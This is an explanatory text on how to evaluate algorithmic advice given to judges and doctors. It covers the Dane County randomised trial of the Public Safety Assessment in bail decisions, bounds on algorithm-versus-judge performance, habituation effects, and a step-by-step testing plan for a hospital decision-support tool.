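Suppose 80% of patients recover when doctors have no advice and 82% when they do, and doctors choose the recommended action in 60% of cases without advice and 70% with it. Offering the advice raises recovery by 2 percentage points. If that gain comes entirely from the 10% of cases where the advice changed the doctor's choice, following it raised recovery in those cases by 20 percentage points (2/0.10).

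This calculation requires that the advice is assigned at random, changes some choices, never pushes anyone away from the recommended action, and affects patients only through whether the doctor takes that action. Randomisation ensures the first condition, and the agreement figures show whether the second holds, but the other two can easily fail.

A sepsis warning may bring a doctor to the bedside an hour earlier, which helps the patient even if the doctor rejects the recommended drug. The formula would count that benefit as an effect of the drug. The same problem arises when a doctor adjusts a dose only partway toward the recommendation, because the patient's outcome changes without any change in measured agreement.

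Suppose that in 100 cases the advice moves 12 of the doctor's choices towards the recommendation, each with a benefit of 1. It also irritates the doctor into moving 2 choices away from the recommendation, each with a harm of 6. The total benefit of 12 and the total harm of 12 cancel, so the formula gives an effect of 0, even though every patient for whom the doctor followed the advice benefited.

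Even when all the conditions hold, the 20-point gain applies only to the choices that the advice changed. In the earlier example, doctors who received advice still overrode it in 30% of cases. A hospital that forced them to comply couldn't expect the same gain in those cases, since the doctors may have had good reasons to refuse.

### The bail trial in Dane County

The Dane County trial of the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) tested advice in a working court, enrolling cases from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, describe it as the first real-world randomised trial of how risk scores affect judges' decisions.

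A court employee numbered the cases in the order they arrived. Clerks calculated the PSA for every case, and if the case number was even, they gave the judge a printout with the scores, the recommendation and the supporting criminal history. In every case the judge also had a police affidavit describing the arrest, and she sometimes heard about the arrestee's job and family from the defence. She could demand cash bail or release the person on a signature bond, a signed promise to return.

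The published analyses cover 1,891 arrestees from the first 12 months, about 40% of enrolled cases, with a year of follow-up for each. Imai and colleagues report the following counts of new crimes.

| | PSA not shown (943 cases) | PSA shown (948 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, new crime | 211 (22.4%) | 202 (21.3%) |
| Signature bond, no new crime | 494 (52.4%) | 503 (53.1%) |
| Cash bail | 238 (25.2%) | 243 (25.6%) |

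Ben-Michael and colleagues call a decision mistaken if the judge gave a signature bond to someone who then misbehaved, or demanded cash from someone who would have behaved on a signature bond. The top row shows the first mistake, which was 1.1 percentage points less common with the PSA. Nobody can count the second mistake, but the trial data still show how much its rate changed.

Let G be the share of arrestees who would commit no new crime on a signature bond. Because the case numbers split arrestees effectively at random, G should be about the same in both groups. Without the PSA, the judge gave signature bonds to 52.4% of arrestees who then committed no crime, so she demanded unnecessary bail from G − 52.4%. With the PSA, the figure was G − 53.1%. G cancels when the two are subtracted, so unnecessary demands for bail were 0.7 points lower with the PSA. In total, mistakes fell by about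 1.7 points.

That fall could easily be chance. In these raw counts, the 95% interval for the change in the mistake rate runs from a fall of about 9 percentage points to a rise of 5.5. Ben-Michael and colleagues used slightly updated data and adjusted for arrestees' characteristics. They found no significant change for missed court dates, new crimes or new violent crimes, and they describe their estimates as relatively precise.

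I read this result as inconclusive about the PSA's value. If the PSA never moved the judge away from its recommendation, the 5.6-point rise in her agreement means it changed about 5.6% of her decisions, so it could not have raised or lowered the share of mistakes by more than that. The interval from the raw counts covers nearly that whole range, so the changed decisions could have been almost all improvements or almost all mistakes. Detecting a 2-point change reliably with this simple comparison would take about 50,000 cases.

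The method also assumes that the PSA could affect an arrestee's behaviour only through the judge's choice between cash bail and a signature bond. The judge could also impose conditions that the analysis leaves out, such as drug tests or monitoring. If the PSA led her to add monitoring to some signature bonds, the monitoring might have changed how those arrestees behaved.

Imai and colleagues found suggestive evidence that the PSA made the judge more lenient towards women and stricter towards men it scored as risky. Among women, the raw counts show a change only for those who were non-white. Of these, 17 out of 81 faced cash bail without the PSA and 6 out of 73 with it. These are small numbers from one of several subgroups, so a larger sample might not show the same pattern.

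### Comparing the judge with the algorithm alone

Ben-Michael and colleagues could calculate limits on how well the PSA alone would have done in Dane County, even though it never decided an arrestee's case by itself. In the group without the PSA printout, the judge gave a signature bond to 195 people for whom the PSA recommended cash, and demanded cash from 89 for whom it recommended a signature bond. In all other cases the judge and the PSA agreed, so neither could do better.

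The court saw what the 195 did. Suppose, for illustration, that 45 of them committed a new crime. The PSA would have been right about those 45 and wrong about the other 150, so it would have made 105 more mistakes than the judge. Nobody knows what the 89 would have done on a signature bond. If none of them would have committed a new crime, the judge made 89 more mistakes than the PSA on these cases, and if all of them would have, the PSA would have made 89 more than the judge. Overall, the PSA would have made between 16 and 194 more mistakes than the judge. Ben-Michael and colleagues narrow such ranges by also using the other group, in which the judge released some similar people.

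In that study, the PSA alone would have demanded unnecessary cash bail substantially more often than the judge, especially from non-white arrestees. Whether it would have been worse overall depends on how bad unnecessary bail is compared with the outcome bail is meant to prevent. The data clearly favour the judge only if unnecessary bail is at least 1.63 times as bad as a missed court date, or at least 0.35 times as bad as a new violent crime. They did not clearly favour the PSA at any ratio between 0.01 and 100.

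The result for violent crime is less impressive than it looks, because only about 5% of arrestees committed a violent crime. Almost every demand for bail therefore counts as unnecessary by that measure, and a harsher rule is bound to score worse. The PSA was harsher than the judge, recommending bail in 36% of cases, while the judge demanded it in about 25%.

The choice of cutoff helps to reconcile the Dane County trial with the study by Angelova and colleagues, in which an algorithm beat most judges. They compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate, whereas the Dane County comparison uses the PSA's actual recommendations. Some of the PSA's deficit may therefore come from the county's cutoff, which the county could change, and not from a poor ranking of arrestees. The Dane County analysis also covers only one judge, with and without the PSA, so another judge might do worse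 than the instrument or use it better.

Ben-Michael and colleagues also studied when the judge should see the PSA. Their best rule was to show it only when all three risk scores were high, which cut mistakes about new crimes by roughly one percentage point compared with never showing it.

The county planned to print the PSA for all eligible defendants in custody from 3 January 2020, according to a county memo, *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance* (Clark-Bernhardt, 2019). This would leave no new group of cases decided without the PSA for later comparisons. Much of the evidence was still to come, because the researchers were to follow each arrestee for two years. The published analyses are interim, but *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) summarises the trial's final report.

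### Judging a new rule from old data

A trial is expensive, so a designer will want to reuse its data to test other rules. Ben-Michael and colleagues' method can compare the judge with any algorithm that could have decided the same cases alone. They gave the PSA's inputs to Llama 3, a language model from Meta, and had it choose bail or release. It chose unnecessary bail far more often than the judge did. Newer models may do better, and researchers could test them on the same records without another trial.

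Testing a new rule for giving advice is harder, because the designer has to know how people would respond. The designer can learn this from old data if the advice was shown at random. Suppose a hospital showed a warning for a random half of its patients and now wants to know what would happen if it showed the warning only for patients over 70. It can estimate this from the records that fit the new rule, which are those of patients over 70 with the warning and younger patients without it.

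| | Recovered with the warning | Recovered without it |
|---|---|---|
| Patients over 70 (half of all patients) | 78% | 74% |
| Younger patients | 88% | 90% |

The new rule should give a recovery rate of (78 + 90)/2 = 84%, compared with 83% if every patient's doctor sees the warning and 82% if none does.

If the hospital instead showed warnings only on day shifts, it would have to adjust for every relevant difference between day and night patients, some of which may appear only in written notes. *Triage Score* (2026) develops ways to evaluate and learn new risk scores from human decisions and applies them to a randomised trial of the PSA in Utah. It uses generative AI to help account for information in the police affidavits that a table of ages and prior convictions would miss.

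Old data can't show how people would have responded to advice they never received. When the PSA recommended cash bail in Dane County, the judge saw either that recommendation or none. The trial therefore provides no direct evidence of what she would have done if a new instrument had recommended a signature bond for the same person.

People may also respond differently to the same recommendation when it comes from a different rule. Suppose a system flags 10 patients a day, doctors act on half the flags, and each flag they act on brings a benefit of 1, for a total of 5 a day. A more sensitive version flags those patients and 30 others, for whom acting brings a benefit of 0.3 each. If doctors still acted on half the flags, the total would be 0.5 × (10 + 9) = 9.5. But if 40 flags a day tire them and they act on only a fifth, the total would be 0.2 × 19 = 3.8, which is less than with the old version.

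Old data can help a designer choose which rules to try, but the designer still has to test the chosen rule. The hiring experiment in *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human-AI Complementarity* is a model for such a test because it randomly varied which recommendation algorithm each person used.

### Effects that change with experience

Users may respond differently to their hundredth recommendation than to their first. Wang and Baiocchi define four effects for any point in a trial. The table uses invented results for a doctor's hundredth case.

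| Doctors' experience with the advice | Correct decisions on case 100 |
|---|---|
| Never had it | 70% |
| Get it for the first time on case 100 | 78% |
| Have had it on all 100 cases | 74% |
| Had it on 99 cases, lose it on case 100 | 66% |

The immediate effect is 78 − 70 = +8 points. The habituation effect, which comes from repeated use, is 74 − 78 = −4 points. Their sum, +4, is the global effect, which is the difference between always and never having the advice. The skilling effect is 66 − 70 = −4 points, so doctors who lose the advice do worse than if they had never had it.

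A hospital that measured only the +4 would miss that the benefit has halved since doctors first saw the advice and that they have become worse at working without it. If the immediate effect were negative and habituation positive, doctors would be learning to use the system, and the hospital should let them practise before they use it on patients. When the benefit shrinks, the figures don't show whether doctors have started to accept all the advice or ignore all of it, so Wang and Baiocchi suggest interviewing them.

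Experience also distorts trials that decide separately for each case whether to show the advice, as the Dane County trial did, because participants see less advice than they would in normal use. Suppose doctors' agreement with the advice rises in proportion to how often they see it, by 20 points if they see it in every case, and the advice is right 90% of the time. Each extra point of agreement adds 0.9 points of accuracy from cases where the advice is right and removes 0.1 from cases where it is wrong, a net gain of 0.8. In a trial that shows the advice in half the cases, agreement rises by only 10 points, so the trial understates the benefit by 10 × 0.8 = 8 points.

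The trial will instead overstate the benefit if wrong advice gradually makes doctors ignore the system, because this will happen more slowly in the trial than in normal use. Imai and colleagues found no evidence in Dane County that earlier cases influenced later ones, but Wang and Baiocchi note that the test may have lacked the power to detect such an influence.

One recommended design is the stepped double wedge. Some doctors always have the advice and some never do. Others start to receive it at different times, chosen at random, and the rest begin with it and lose it at different times. At each point, the trial contains all the groups in the table above.

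This design needs many doctors. With 10 time periods, it has 20 groups. In Wang and Baiocchi's simulations of growing agreement, it needed more than about 175 doctors to estimate the global effect more accurately than randomising each case when past exposure had a strong influence, and more than about 3,700 when the influence was weak. A hospital with fewer doctors that wants only the global effect can randomly assign each doctor to always receive the advice or never receive it.

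Wang and Baiocchi also reviewed 274 trials of algorithmic assistance published between January 2023 and June 2026. Although every trial included people who used the algorithm repeatedly, only 51 (19%) examined whether its effect changed with use or lasted after people lost access. The median trial had 89 decision-makers, and three-quarters took place in a laboratory or used written scenarios. An AI tool found the papers and extracted the data, and one researcher checked the results and made many corrections, so the counts are approximate.

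### A test plan for a hospital tool

A hospital can start by having the system calculate a recommendation for every patient without showing it to anyone. This reveals what doctors do without advice and how often they already choose the recommended action. If they do so in 90% of cases and would follow the advice in 30% of the rest, the system will change only 3% of decisions. The hospital can then work out how many patients a trial would need, or decide that the system isn't worth testing.

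Before launch, the hospital should recompute the expected results over the plausible range of θ, as Grand-Clément and Pauphilet recommend. For sequential decisions, it should check the whole range, because results can be worst in the middle. It should also vary which recommendations doctors follow. Suppose the advice differs from a doctor's own choice in 100 cases, and is better by 1 unit in 90 of them and worse by 5 units in the other 10. Each doctor below follows 50 of the 100 recommendations.

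| | Good advice followed | Bad advice followed | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows advice at random | 45 of 90 | 5 of 10 | 45 − 25 = +20 |
| Rejects most of the bad advice | 49 of 90 | 1 of 10 | 49 − 5 = +44 |
| Accepts most of the bad advice | 41 of 90 | 9 of 10 | 41 − 45 = −4 |

All three have a θ of 0.5, but the last would do better without the system. If a plausible pattern of mistakes makes the result negative, the hospital should withhold the advice where it is least reliable, or first test whether its doctors can recognise bad recommendations.

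Once doctors can see the advice, the hospital should ask them to record their own choice before they look at it, at least for a sample of patients. Averages can hide many changes in individual decisions. In *Intricacies of human–AI interaction in dynamic decision-making for precision oncology*, 17 evaluators made treatment decisions for cancer patients, first unaided and then with AI assistance. Most statistical tests found no overall shift, yet the evaluators changed 41 of 72 decisions for lung cancer and 34 of 72 for liver cancer. Some of these changes may have been second thoughts unrelated to the AI.

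Having doctors record a choice before they see the advice may change how they use it, so the hospital should do this in a random sample of cases and compare them with the others. For every case, the system should log the recommendation it displayed, the software version, the chosen action, the outcome and the reason for any override. Doctors can quickly pick a reason from a short list, such as "allergy" or "patient refused", and add a note if needed. These reasons are only the doctors' own accounts, but when many are similar, the system may be missing a relevant fact.

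A randomised trial is ethical while nobody knows whether the advice helps patients. If the hospital can't give the tool to everyone at once, it can randomise the order in which wards receive it. Randomising wards or whole sites is often better than randomising doctors, because colleagues discuss cases and compete for the same intensive-care beds. The main analysis should compare all patients whose doctors were offered the advice, including those whose doctors ignored it, with all patients whose doctors weren't.

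After the trial, the hospital needs to keep checking, because patients, doctors and software all change. If doctors' agreement with the system climbs from 70% to 90%, the system could have improved or doctors could have stopped checking it. The rereading test with planted errors, suggested earlier for radiologists, can help tell these apart, and a small, randomly chosen group without the advice, rotated every few months, would show whether the advice still helps. If the evidence of benefit becomes so strong that withholding the advice would be unethical, the hospital can compare software versions instead. When the supplier changes the algorithm, the old results no longer establish that the tool works, and the hospital should first run the new version without showing doctors its recommendations.
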